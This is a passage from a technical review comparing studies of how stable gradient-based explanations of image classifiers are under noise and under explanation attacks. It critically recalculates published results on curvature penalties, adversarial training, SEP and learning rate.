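The curvature penalty gives the cleanest comparison. Among networks with softplus at $\beta = 10$ and no weight decay, the one without a penalty had an accuracy of 85.61 per cent. When noise of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range was added to the pictures, the correlation between its explanations before and after was only 0.34. With $\zeta = 10^{-5}$, the correlation was 0.84 and the accuracy was 85.56 per cent, a difference of five pictures in 10,000. The average size of the Hessian fell from 504 to 8.5. Larger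 penalties reduced accuracy more. A tenfold increase raised the correlation to 0.90 but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, and at $\zeta = 10^{-2}$ accuracy was down to 80.07 per cent.

The other two measures had similar effects. In ReLU networks, increasing weight decay raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.62, while accuracy rose only from 85.75 to 86.10 per cent. Doubling the decay again added only 0.02 to the correlation and cut accuracy to 81.41 per cent. Without weight decay, reducing $\beta$ from 10 to 1 raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.61 and left accuracy at about 85.6 per cent.

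Each setting had only one network, so small differences might not recur in a second training run. But the rise from 0.34 to 0.84 is large, and the correlation climbed steadily as the penalty grew. Changed predictions probably do not explain most of the rise. The averages include any picture whose label the noise altered, but the same two networks also differed at the lowest noise level, 0.5 per cent, where the correlation was 0.81 without the penalty and 0.98 with it.

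Dombrowski and colleagues then combined moderate weight decay, softplus with $\beta = 10$ and a penalty of $\zeta = 10^{-6}$, and tested five explanation methods. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the prediction backwards from layer to layer according to fixed rules. The correlations after noise of 2.5 per cent were these:

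| Explanation method | Original network | Combined measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The network with the combined measures was also more accurate, at 88.24 per cent against 85.75, because of weight decay. A ReLU network with the same weight decay but without softplus or the curvature penalty reached 88.63 per cent, with a correlation of 0.45 for the plain gradient. Adding softplus and the curvature penalty raised the correlation to 0.73 and lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points. The improvement in correlation was similar with Laplace noise but smaller with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels black or white.

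The size of the Hessian imperfectly predicted stability. One softplus network with strong weight decay and no curvature penalty had an average Hessian of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64, whereas the network with $\zeta = 10^{-5}$ had an average Hessian of 8.5 and a correlation of 0.84. Weight decay probably shrinks the gradient along with the curvature, in which case the normalised curvature of Srinivas and colleagues would be a better predictor. Dombrowski and colleagues did not report the gradient lengths needed to confirm this.

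The networks with more stable explanations may also have withstood adversarial attacks better. Dombrowski and colleagues mention that other researchers had already proposed a related curvature penalty as a defence against ordinary adversarial attacks. If the penalty had that effect here too, explanation stability and adversarial robustness rose together while accuracy stayed the same.

### Explanation attacks on increasingly robust classifiers

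Chen and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy as well. They first posted their study in 2024, and Chen and colleagues published the current version with the Association for Computing Machinery in December 2025. They began with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose strength $\alpha$ can take any value from zero upwards:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \alpha \, \text{KL}\big(p(x), \, p(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

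Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for picture $x$. The cross-entropy CE penalises wrong answers on the original picture, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the probabilities shift when an attacker replaces $x$ with $x_{\text{adv}}$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training.

To test the explanations, Chen and colleagues chose 150 test pictures, 15 from each of ten clusters of pictures with similar internal features. They attacked every ordered pair, 22,350 in all. In each pair the attack searches for a small change $\delta$ to a victim picture $x_v$ that makes its explanation resemble that of a target picture $x_t$, while a further term in the search keeps the classification the same. The explanation loss is the remaining distance:

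$$\mathcal{L}_e = \|\Phi(x_v + \delta) - \Phi(x_t)\|$$

The starting loss is this distance before the attack, with $\delta = 0$, and the final loss is the distance afterwards. Chen and colleagues treat a higher final loss as greater explanation robustness, because the attack has ended further from its target. The table below gives their results for a small network with three convolutional layers (ConvNet), trained on CIFAR-10 and explained with gradient times input. Losses are in units of $10^{-7}$. The last column, which is not in their paper, divides the final loss by the starting loss.

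| $\alpha$ | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Starting loss | Final loss | Final ÷ starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.08 | 0.00 | 10.375 | 6.206 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 75.60 | 23.57 | 16.635 | 10.640 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 72.63 | 28.31 | 17.271 | 10.946 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 69.56 | 31.77 | 17.290 | 10.965 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 65.63 | 33.28 | 18.004 | 11.293 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 64.50 | 33.98 | 18.278 | 11.469 | 0.63 |
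| 10 | 60.26 | 34.87 | 18.643 | 11.592 | 0.62 |

Final loss rises with adversarial accuracy, as the linked view predicts, but the starting loss rises by almost the same proportion. The starting loss involves no attack and measures how much the explanations of two different photographs differ. The attack removed 40 per cent of this initial distance on the ordinary network and 38 per cent on the most robust one.

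The final loss can be a very misleading measure of explanation stability, which concerns how far a heatmap moves from where it began. The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels has the same plain gradient for every photograph, so the starting and final losses are both zero. No attack can change this explanation, yet by Chen and colleagues' criterion it has the lowest possible robustness. The final loss does suit the narrower purpose of judging whether an attacker has made one picture's heatmap pass for a particular other heatmap, since the attack has failed if the two still look different, whatever the reason.

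The scale of the heatmaps may also distort the loss. If the maps are raw products of gradient and input, a network with gradients twice as long has twice the loss. The published formula contains no rescaling, but the size of the CIFAR-10 losses may mean that each map was rescaled to sum to one. Spread over the picture's 1,024 pixels, that total gives scores of about 0.001, and their square, a millionth, is roughly the size of the losses. But the ImageNet losses reach 0.00014, which is more than the mean squared difference between two such maps could be at the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

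Rescaling would not make the final loss a good measure of stability either, because the distance also depends on how concentrated the maps are. Sparser maps are further apart before any attack begins. For example, if two maps each spread a total of one evenly over $k$ pixels and have no pixel in common, their squared distance is $2/k$, which is 0.02 for 100 pixels and 0.1 for 20.

Dividing by the starting loss cancels a common scale factor and partly adjusts for concentration. A ratio of 1 means the attack came no closer to its target, and 0 means it reached the target. If the losses are squared distances, the square root of the ratio gives the fraction of the starting distance that remains, and the models keep the same order. The ratio is imperfect because it measures only movement towards a chosen target and is undefined when all explanations are identical.

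### Flattened and sharpened explanations

Chen and colleagues next tried to change the explanations while leaving classification robustness alone. Their method, SEP, adds a term to adversarial training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(p(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \lambda \, \|\Phi(x + \varepsilon) - \Phi(x)\|$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. With a positive $\lambda$, training penalises any change in the explanation under noise. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 50{,}000$ and describe the effect as flattening the explanation landscape. With a negative $\lambda$, such as the $-1{,}900$ that they list for the 18-layer network ResNet18, training favours explanations that change more, which sharpens the landscape. The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, again with gradient times input and losses in units of $10^{-7}$, were these:

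| Training | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Starting loss | Final loss | Final ÷ starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.32 | 0.00 | 13.982 | 6.130 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial only | 67.22 | 29.09 | 31.959 | 21.879 | 0.68 |
| Flattened | 66.68 | 29.69 | 11.962 | 7.958 | 0.67 |
| Sharpened | 39.17 | 29.32 | 70.159 | 36.276 | 0.52 |

The three adversarially trained networks all have an adversarial accuracy of about 29 per cent, but their final loss ranges from 7.958 to 36.276. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness and explanation robustness are not inherently linked. They also conclude that a flatter explanation landscape makes explanations easier to attack than a sharper one does.

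Dividing the final loss by the starting loss reverses the order of the flattened and sharpened networks. The attack removed a third of the initial distance for the flattened network and almost half for the sharpened one. The sharpened network's final loss is high because its explanations were far apart to begin with. In a summary on Chen's website, Chen and colleagues likewise attribute explanation robustness mainly to a high starting loss. This follows largely from how they define robustness, though they present it as a discovery about how explanations resist attack.

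This pair of networks also controls poorly for performance. The sharpened network labels 39.17 per cent of the clean pictures correctly, against 66.68 per cent for the flattened one. If the pictures each network labels correctly under attack are among those it labelled correctly beforehand, about 45 per cent of the flattened network's correct answers survive, compared with 75 per cent of the sharpened network's. The networks therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker can overturn a correct answer, despite their equal adversarial accuracy. When Chen and colleagues attacked the plain gradients of the same two networks instead, the ratios were nearly the same, at 0.62 and 0.60.

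Better-matched networks come from MNIST, where accuracy barely changed. The table includes MobileNetV2, a compact network for image classification:

| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Starting loss | Final loss | Final ÷ starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, adversarial only | 99.00 | 89.92 | 373 | 299 | 0.80 |
| ConvNet, flattened | 98.80 | 89.40 | 93 | 62 | 0.66 |
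| ConvNet, sharpened | 98.97 | 90.34 | 806 | 657 | 0.82 |
| MobileNetV2, adversarial only | 98.29 | 94.19 | 4,328 | 3,356 | 0.78 |
| MobileNetV2, flattened | 98.36 | 94.25 | 320 | 273 | 0.85 |
| MobileNetV2, sharpened | 98.33 | 94.23 | 8,134 | 4,455 | 0.55 |

The three MobileNetV2 networks differ by at most 0.07 points in both accuracy and adversarial accuracy, but the share of the distance left after an attack ranges from 0.55 to 0.85. The recalculated results therefore still support treating explanation stability as separate from accuracy and robustness, which requires only that equally robust classifiers differ in stability, regardless of which is more stable. On the same data, flattening lowered the share left after an attack for ConvNet and raised it for MobileNetV2, so the results don't show that flattening consistently changes stability in one direction.

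The remaining results are just as mixed. The flattened network had the higher ratio in five of ten comparisons across ConvNet and ResNet18 on five image datasets, and in two of eight with MobileNetV2 and Wide ResNet, a wider variant of ResNet18. The reversal in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is therefore no more general than the direction Chen and colleagues propose. Their most detailed series, five values of $\lambda$ for ConvNet on CIFAR-10, follows their direction, but weakly. The ratio rises only from 0.36 to 0.40 while the final loss rises sixfold, from 1.269 to 7.590.

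Chen and colleagues measured adversarial accuracy with ten steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient of the training loss. Sharpening makes gradients more erratic, which could weaken the attack and make a network look more robust than it is. The sharpened networks' equal adversarial accuracy may therefore be partly an artifact of the attack. This objection does not apply to the comparison between flattening and adversarial training alone. For ConvNet on MNIST, these two versions have nearly equal accuracy and adversarial accuracy but ratios of 0.66 and 0.80.

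Adversarial accuracy did not stay constant in every experiment. On CIFAR-10 it was 23.27 per cent for the flattened MobileNetV2 and 15.30 per cent for the sharpened one. When Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 with the plain gradient in the SEP term, it was 37.69 per cent for the flattened network and 32.28 per cent for the sharpened one. They show that explanation robustness can vary while classification robustness stays fixed, but not that SEP always leaves classification robustness unchanged.

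The two kinds of robustness remain partly linked. Adversarial training alone gave a higher ratio than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and data set. The exceptions were ConvNet and MobileNetV2, on one data set each. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 0.44 to 0.68. The nearly constant ratio in the TRADES series is therefore unusual. In most of these networks, adversarial training seems to hinder explanation attacks, which is a weaker effect than protecting against them. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) investigates adversarial training as a defence for methods such as Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions rather than single pixels.

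### The scale of the noise and the errors in the tables

The noise in the SEP term is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe it as standard Gaussian noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, and give no factor that reduces it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of that size would hide the image. It is forty times the strongest noise in Dombrowski and colleagues' main experiments, and about thirty times the largest change per pixel that Chen and colleagues allow in adversarial attacks on colour images. Few predictions would stay the same under this noise, so the training term would not compare explanations of the same decision.

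Either the experiments used a smaller scale that the description omits, or SEP trained the explanation of a photograph to resemble the explanation of nearly pure noise. In the second case, a positive $\lambda$ would tend to make all explanations alike. That would explain the flattened networks' low starting losses, which would then not be evidence of stability under a small disturbance.

Chen and colleagues checked that SEP changes curvature in the intended direction. They computed the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the explanation loss and found much lower values for flattened networks and higher values for sharpened ones. However, eigenvalues grow with the scale of the loss, and the sharpened networks have larger losses. Unless the eigenvalues are divided by that scale, it is unclear how much of the difference is extra curvature.

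Some of the published figures cannot be right. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ConvNet has an accuracy of 62.85 per cent after adversarial training and an adversarial accuracy of 73.98 per cent. The flattened version has 69.88 and 86.81 per cent. True adversarial accuracy can never exceed accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. The gap might arise because a network trained only on altered pictures classifies them better than clean ones, or because the evaluation contains an error. In either case, the attack failed to find mistakes that the network makes, so these rows are not evidence about classification robustness.

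Other rows appear to contain copying errors. For ConvNet on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training alone, the final loss is 6.906 in the main results but 6.206 in the series for different values of $\lambda$, which is also the final loss of the ordinary network. In a test that combines SEP with TRADES, the ResNet18 baseline matches the ConvNet baseline almost digit for digit in both losses, in accuracy and in adversarial accuracy. None of these errors affects the MNIST comparison, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment with a stated noise scale and several training runs per setting.

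A repetition should also measure how stable the flattened and sharpened networks' explanations are under random noise, which would connect the two studies. Chen and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength to the victim pictures, but they plotted the distance to the target's explanation instead of the distance to the victim's own original explanation, so their plots don't measure this stability. Dombrowski and colleagues' correlation test would measure it directly if applied to networks with matched accuracy and adversarial accuracy.

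## The view that robust classifiers give stable explanations

Adversarial training made explanations harder to attack in most of the networks that Chen and colleagues tested. Those who think robust classification and robust explanations are linked argue that a network resists attack because its scores change smoothly as the input changes, and that smooth scores should also give similar explanations for similar inputs. Theorems support this argument most clearly for methods that remove features and observe how the output changes, and only weakly for the plain gradient. In experiments, however, adversarial training has its clearest effect on gradients.

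### What a smooth predictor guarantees

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, begin by measuring how smooth a predictor is on typical data. They draw pairs of inputs from the data and keep those at most $r$ apart. A predictor $f$ is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for most of these pairs, its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs:

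$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x') - f(x)| \le L \, \|x' - x\| \;\big|\; \|x' - x\| \le r\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The astuteness of an explanation method is the corresponding probability for explanations:

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \mathbb{P}\big[\,\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\| \le \lambda \, \|x' - x\| \;\big|\; \|x' - x\| \le r\,\big]$$

An astuteness of 0.9 at $\lambda = 5$ means that for nine out of ten pairs of nearby inputs, the explanation changes by at most five times the distance between the inputs. Astuteness describes the whole dataset and allows exceptions, unlike the local Lipschitz ratio, which is determined by the worst neighbour of a single picture.

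The link between the two probabilities is easiest to see for methods that remove one feature at a time. The score of pixel $i$ is then the drop in output when that pixel becomes zero:

$$\Phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Suppose the limit $L$ holds for whole pictures and for pictures with a pixel missing. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the first term by at most $L\|x' - x\|$. It changes the second by no more than that, because setting the same pixel to zero in both pictures cannot push them further apart. Each score therefore changes by at most $2L\|x' - x\|$, and combining $d$ scores into one straight-line distance adds a factor of $\sqrt{d}$:

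$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\, L \, \|x' - x\|$$

Khan and colleagues state guarantees of this form for three families of methods:

| Method | Score of a feature | $\lambda$ | Condition on the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average effect of adding the feature to every subset of the others | $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ | $L$ holds for most pairs, and the data distribution also covers masked inputs |
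| Single-feature removal, such as occlusion | Drop in output without the feature | $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ | $L$ holds for most pairs |
| RISE | Average output over random masks that keep the feature | $\sqrt{d}\,L$ | $L$ holds for every nearby pair |

For SHAP, the share of pairs that break the guarantee can exceed $\alpha$. It approaches $\alpha$ only if masked inputs are very rare in the data, and otherwise the theorem gives no upper limit on it. Khan and colleagues claim that single-feature removal needs no such condition. This is puzzling because the second term in single-feature removal is the output for a masked picture, and a limit that holds for most pairs of photographs may not hold once pixels are missing.

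The guarantees are also loose. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so even a predictor with $L = 1$ gets a $\lambda$ of about 111. Khan and colleagues compared guaranteed and measured astuteness for four kinds of classifier on seven datasets. The measured value was higher in every case, with average gaps ranging from 0.003 to 0.761.

They also trained a four-layer network with a tight, a loose or no limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant. The tighter the limit, the smaller the $\lambda$ at which astuteness reached 1. This agrees with the theory, but differences in output scale could produce the same pattern, because shrinking a network's output also shrinks its SHAP scores, which raises astuteness at a fixed $\lambda$.

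To estimate smoothness, Khan and colleagues set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as near. Such a pair could be two different handwritten digits rather than a photograph and its noisy copy, and the definition does not require both to have the same predicted class. Astuteness at this radius measures whether explanations vary gradually across a dataset, a broader property than stability under benign noise.

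Some explanation methods can undo the benefit of a smooth predictor. Khan and colleagues give the example of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the predictor's outputs for altered inputs. On tabular data, LIME can first sort each feature's values into bins. Two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin's edge may get completely different explanations, however smooth the predictor is.

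### Why the guarantee weakens for gradients

None of the three theorems covers the plain gradient. The reason becomes clear if we replace the removal of a pixel with a small brightening of size $h$ and divide the change in output by $h$:

$$\Phi_i^{(h)}(x) = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ is the picture with a 1 at pixel $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The same argument as before shows that this score changes by at most $2L\|x' - x\|/h$. With $h = 1$ the division does nothing, but with $h = 0.01$ it makes the limit a hundred times larger. The gradient is what remains as $h$ shrinks to zero, and by then the limit is infinite. In the rippled classifier, the ripple can change a removal score by at most 0.04 but can change the gradient by up to 20.

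SmoothGrad lies between the two. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work by Sushant Agarwal and others, who proved that its stability depends on the largest gradient of the predictor. A standard identity shows why. With infinitely many noisy copies, SmoothGrad equals an average that contains no derivatives:

$$\text{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big]$$

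If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$, it follows that

$$\|\text{SG}(x') - \text{SG}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \, \frac{L}{\sigma} \, \|x' - x\| \approx 0.8 \, \frac{L}{\sigma} \, \|x' - x\|$$

The noise level $\sigma$ now plays the role that $h$ did. With $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad changes by at most eight times the distance between the inputs. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the bound is 800 times that distance, and as $\sigma$ approaches zero, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient and the guarantee disappears. The formula also leaves out the sampling error from averaging over 50 copies.

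A limit on slope therefore guarantees stability for explanations that compare outputs over some distance. For the plain gradient, supporters of a link between robustness and stable explanations also need a reason to think that networks with gentle slopes have low curvature.

### Gradients and the nearest decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, look for that reason in the geometry of decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere. A ReLU network applies a different linear function in each region of its input space, so the gradient at a photograph is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the linear function in the photograph's region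 applied everywhere. The nearest real boundary may lie in a different region, where the gradient points in a different direction.

Their first result connects this to explanation stability. Let $x_b$ be the nearest boundary point to the photograph $x$. If the local Lipschitz ratio of the gradient is at most $\lambda$ up to that distance, then

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x_b)\| \le \lambda \, \|x - x_b\|$$

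A stable gradient is therefore close to the gradient at the nearest boundary. This result shows that stable explanations align well with the boundary, but not that attack-resistant networks have stable explanations. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta rely on earlier work for the latter claim. Adversarial training also tends to push the boundary away from the photograph, which raises $\|x - x_b\|$ and loosens the bound unless $\lambda$ falls enough to compensate.

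A second theorem concerns a one-layer ReLU network whose output is averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the gradient does not become too short near the photograph, the difference between the two gradients is at most proportional to $1/\sigma$. The bound for SmoothGrad, which is the gradient of such a smoothed network, depends on $\sigma$ in the same way.

The measurements are more informative about trained networks. Finding the exact nearest boundary takes too much computation for large networks, so Wang, Fredrikson and Datta ran several adversarial attacks and kept the closest successful example. They compared the gradient of the original class's score at the photograph with the gradient at that example. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the two gradients was about 60 for the ordinary network and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it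 was 8.48 for the ordinary network and 0.41, 2.25 and 1.61 for three networks adversarially trained in different ways.

In effect, this measures how much the explanation changes along a line from the photograph to the edge of its class. If the adversarially trained networks do resist attack better, their lines are longer, and a smaller change over a longer distance is good evidence of stability. The weakness is again scale, because a network with gradients fifty times shorter would show the whole CIFAR-10 reduction without any improvement in the direction of its gradients. The line also leads towards another class, so the explanation may change quite differently along it than under random noise.

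### Noise in ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how random noise in an image affects a classifier's gradients. They used two image networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They selected 1,735 photographs from the ImageNet validation set that all four networks classified correctly. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each photograph and compared the plain gradients before and after, using Spearman correlation, SSIM and a correlation of local edge patterns.

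The gradients of the adversarially trained networks were more alike on all three measures. By Spearman correlation, their average similarity was about 36 times that of the ordinary networks. Bansal and colleagues show the averages as bars without printing the values, but a Spearman correlation cannot exceed 1, so the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, which means that noise almost completely reshuffled the ranking of their pixels.

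The ratio is much less informative about how stable the adversarially trained networks were. Correlations of 0.72 and 0.02 give a ratio of 36, and so do 0.36 and 0.01. When the smaller number is this close to zero, a tiny change in it can double or halve the ratio, so "36 times" is not a reliable measure of the size of the benefit.

The noise may also have been strong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 is four times the highest noise level in Dombrowski and colleagues' main experiments. All four networks labelled the clean photographs correctly, but Bansal and colleagues don't mention checking whether the labels stayed the same after noise was added. Ordinary networks may have changed their predictions more often than robust ones. If so, part of the difference between their explanations reflects the changed predictions.

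A related test gives actual values. Bansal and colleagues computed SmoothGrad explanations from 50 noisy copies of each photograph and compared them with explanations from 100 to 800 copies. If the gradient varies a lot from one noisy copy to the next, an average over 50 copies will differ noticeably from an average over 800. The average SSIM values were these:

| Network | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
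|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The photograph stays the same in this test, but the result depends on how much gradients vary under noise. The result supports the same conclusion as the 36-fold ratio, and the test avoids a denominator near zero.

Bansal and colleagues also compared the plain gradients of the ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50, and found an average SSIM of only 0.239. When they replaced the ordinary network's plain gradient with SmoothGrad and increased the number of noisy copies, the similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. They warn that smoothing can make two different networks look alike. The result also fits the idea that adversarial training builds into the network some of the smoothing that SmoothGrad applies from outside.

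The benefit did not extend to every kind of explanation. Sliding-patch explanations cover one square of the image at a time and record how much the class probability drops. When Bansal and colleagues varied the patch size from 5 to 53 pixels, the average SSIM was 0.82 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.69 for the adversarially trained one. LIME explanations, which hide whole patches of similar pixels, showed no consistent advantage either. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training protects against small changes to individual pixels but not against the removal of whole patches.

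This matters for Khan and colleagues' theorems, which require the predictor to be smooth on masked inputs as well as on photographs. Removal methods have the better guarantees, but the usual way of making a network robust, training it on slightly altered photographs, may not make it smooth on masked inputs.

The comparison also separates stability from accuracy, because the less accurate version of each network had the more stable gradients. The adversarially trained GoogLeNet labels 50.94 per cent of the validation photographs correctly, against 68.86 per cent for the ordinary version. For ResNet-50 the figures are 56.25 and 75.59 per cent. But the experiment included only two versions of each network, so it cannot show whether stability keeps rising with adversarial accuracy or whether some other effect of adversarial training is responsible.

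### Learning rate and flatness

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) proposes stabilising gradients without adversarial training by raising the learning rate $\eta$, the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network's weights. The paper argues that a higher learning rate makes explanations more stable.

The first part of the argument is that training can settle only at weights where the loss is flat enough. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature $k$ around its lowest point. Each training step multiplies the distance from that point by $1 - \eta k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $k$ is above $2/\eta$, the weights overshoot by more each time. The limit on curvature is therefore 400 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 at a learning rate of 0.5.

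The second part connects the weights to the input. For the one-layer model $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$, whose input gradient is $h'(w \cdot x)\,w$, the derivative with respect to the weights is $h'(w \cdot x)\,x$. Therefore

$$\|\nabla_w f\|^2 = \frac{\|x\|^2}{\|w\|^2} \, \|\nabla_x f\|^2$$

and a model that responds weakly to changes in its weights also responds weakly to changes in its input, as long as the ratio $\|x\|^2 / \|w\|^2$ does not fall. Deeper networks obey an inequality of the same kind, with a factor $c$ that adds up similar ratios over the layers. Combining the two parts gives a limit of roughly $2/(c\eta)$ on the squared slope of the scores, averaged over the data.

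The theorem assumes that training is stable and close to finished, that the loss has second derivatives, and that $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. Its conclusion is that the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input is lower, on average, after training at the higher rate. The proof does not fully support this. It expresses the curvature as the upper limit minus some slack, with the slack shrinking at higher learning rates. But less slack would bring the curvature closer to its limit, so the curvature need not fall when the limit does.

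A limit on slope is still relevant, because the study explains the logarithm of the predicted class's probability instead of the class score. Inside one region of a ReLU network, the gradient $g_j$ of each class score is constant, but the class probabilities $p_j$ still change with the input. The curvature of the log probability is then

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \, (g_j - \bar{g})(g_j - \bar{g})^{\top}, \qquad \bar{g} = \sum_j p_j \, g_j$$

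If no class score has a slope above $K$, no eigenvalue of $H$ can exceed $K^2$ in size. If the probabilities stay the same, halving all the slopes halves the gradient of the log probability but divides its curvature by four, so the gradient's direction also becomes more stable. For this kind of explanation, smaller slopes can directly improve both stability and resistance to attack, although the formula does not cover the jumps between regions.

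The experiments used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. To remove the effect of scale, the study divides each explanation by its length and measures the distance between the two results, which depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\left\| \frac{\Phi(x)}{\|\Phi(x)\|} - \frac{\Phi(x')}{\|\Phi(x')\|} \right\| = 2 \sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

A value of 0 means the same direction and 2 means opposite directions. The table gives averages over 500 photographs for the plain gradients of a ResNet-50, once with an explanation attack and once with random changes:

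| Training | Accuracy (%) | Change under attack | Change under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.005 | 77 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Learning rate 0.5 | 83 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Penalty on the slope | 84 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU after training | 10 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Raising the learning rate a hundredfold reduced the average change under attack from 0.61, an angle of about 36 degrees, to 0.10, or about 6 degrees. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which directly optimises for flatness by finding weights that can shift slightly without raising the loss, also helped, though less under attack. In the last row, the network did no better than guessing among ten classes after its activation function was replaced following training, and its explanations hardly changed under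 attack.

The attack was probably weak. The ordinary network's Integrated Gradients changed by 0.10 under attack and by 0.20 under random noise, but an effective attack with the same size limit would change them at least as much as noise does. The attack took ten steps of size 0.01 within a limit of 1, so it may have stopped well short of the worst case. The noise results are more reliable, and they show a smaller improvement with the higher learning rate (0.23 to 0.15).

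It is unknown whether the predictions also became harder to attack, because the study compares the training methods by accuracy, explanation sensitivity, compute and the number of settings to tune, but not by adversarial accuracy. The limit on slope suggests that a higher learning rate might also make attacks harder, although an attacker would benefit if the margins shrank too. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 provides little evidence on this, since its training allowed input changes of only 0.0001.

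Training for flatter minima or smaller slopes did not always make explanations more stable. For a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average change in the explanation under attack was 0.35 after ordinary training. A higher learning rate reduced it to 0.24 and adversarial training to 0.18, but penalising the slope raised it to 0.57 and sharpness-aware minimisation raised it to 0.45. Smaller slopes evidently do not guarantee a steadier gradient direction, because the gradient can shrink without its changes shrinking in proportion.

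The type of explanation also matters, because the same change in training can make one explanation of a network more stable and another less stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* also tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. These networks compute attention weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others, and some explanations use these weights instead of gradients. With the higher learning rate, the average change in the plain gradient under attack fell from 0.11 to 0.07, but it rose from 0.12 to 0.35 for attention rollout, a method that combines the weights across layers.

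### Smoothness as a common cause

The best reading of this evidence is that some kinds of training smooth a network, lowering its slope and curvature, and so tend to improve both adversarial robustness and the stability of explanations. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta similarly describe the limit on a model's slope as a link between robust predictions and robust explanations. If so, the two properties are correlated because they share a cause, and neither has to produce the other.

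This accounts for the difference between Bansal and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and for the resemblance between SmoothGrad and the adversarially trained networks' gradients. It also allows for exceptions. The rippled classifier resists attack but has an unstable gradient, SEP changed how far explanations moved in networks with nearly equal adversarial accuracy, and the advantage of adversarial training may shrink on larger datasets. The first two are hard to reconcile with the claim that robust predictions alone make gradients stable.

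Smoothness, the common cause, also covers several separate properties, including slope, curvature and behaviour on masked images, and a training method can improve one without the others. The slope penalty on CIFAR-10 is an example, as are the sliding-patch explanations of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. How closely the two kinds of robustness go together will therefore depend on the training method and the explanation.

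The evidence gives good reason to expect an adversarially trained image network to have steadier gradients than an ordinary version of the same network. In Bansal and colleagues' networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 18 to 19 points. Between two adversarially trained networks, the one with the higher adversarial accuracy need not have the more stable explanations, so stability has to be measured directly.

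## The view that the model's own changes must be removed from the measurement

Adding noise to a photograph changes a network's class scores, hidden-layer values and gradient, even if the label stays the same. A faithful explanation should also change, because it describes what the network computes. Researchers who take this view argue that a raw stability score mixes changes in the network's response with changes in how the explanation method describes the same response. Only the second kind of change is a fault of the method.

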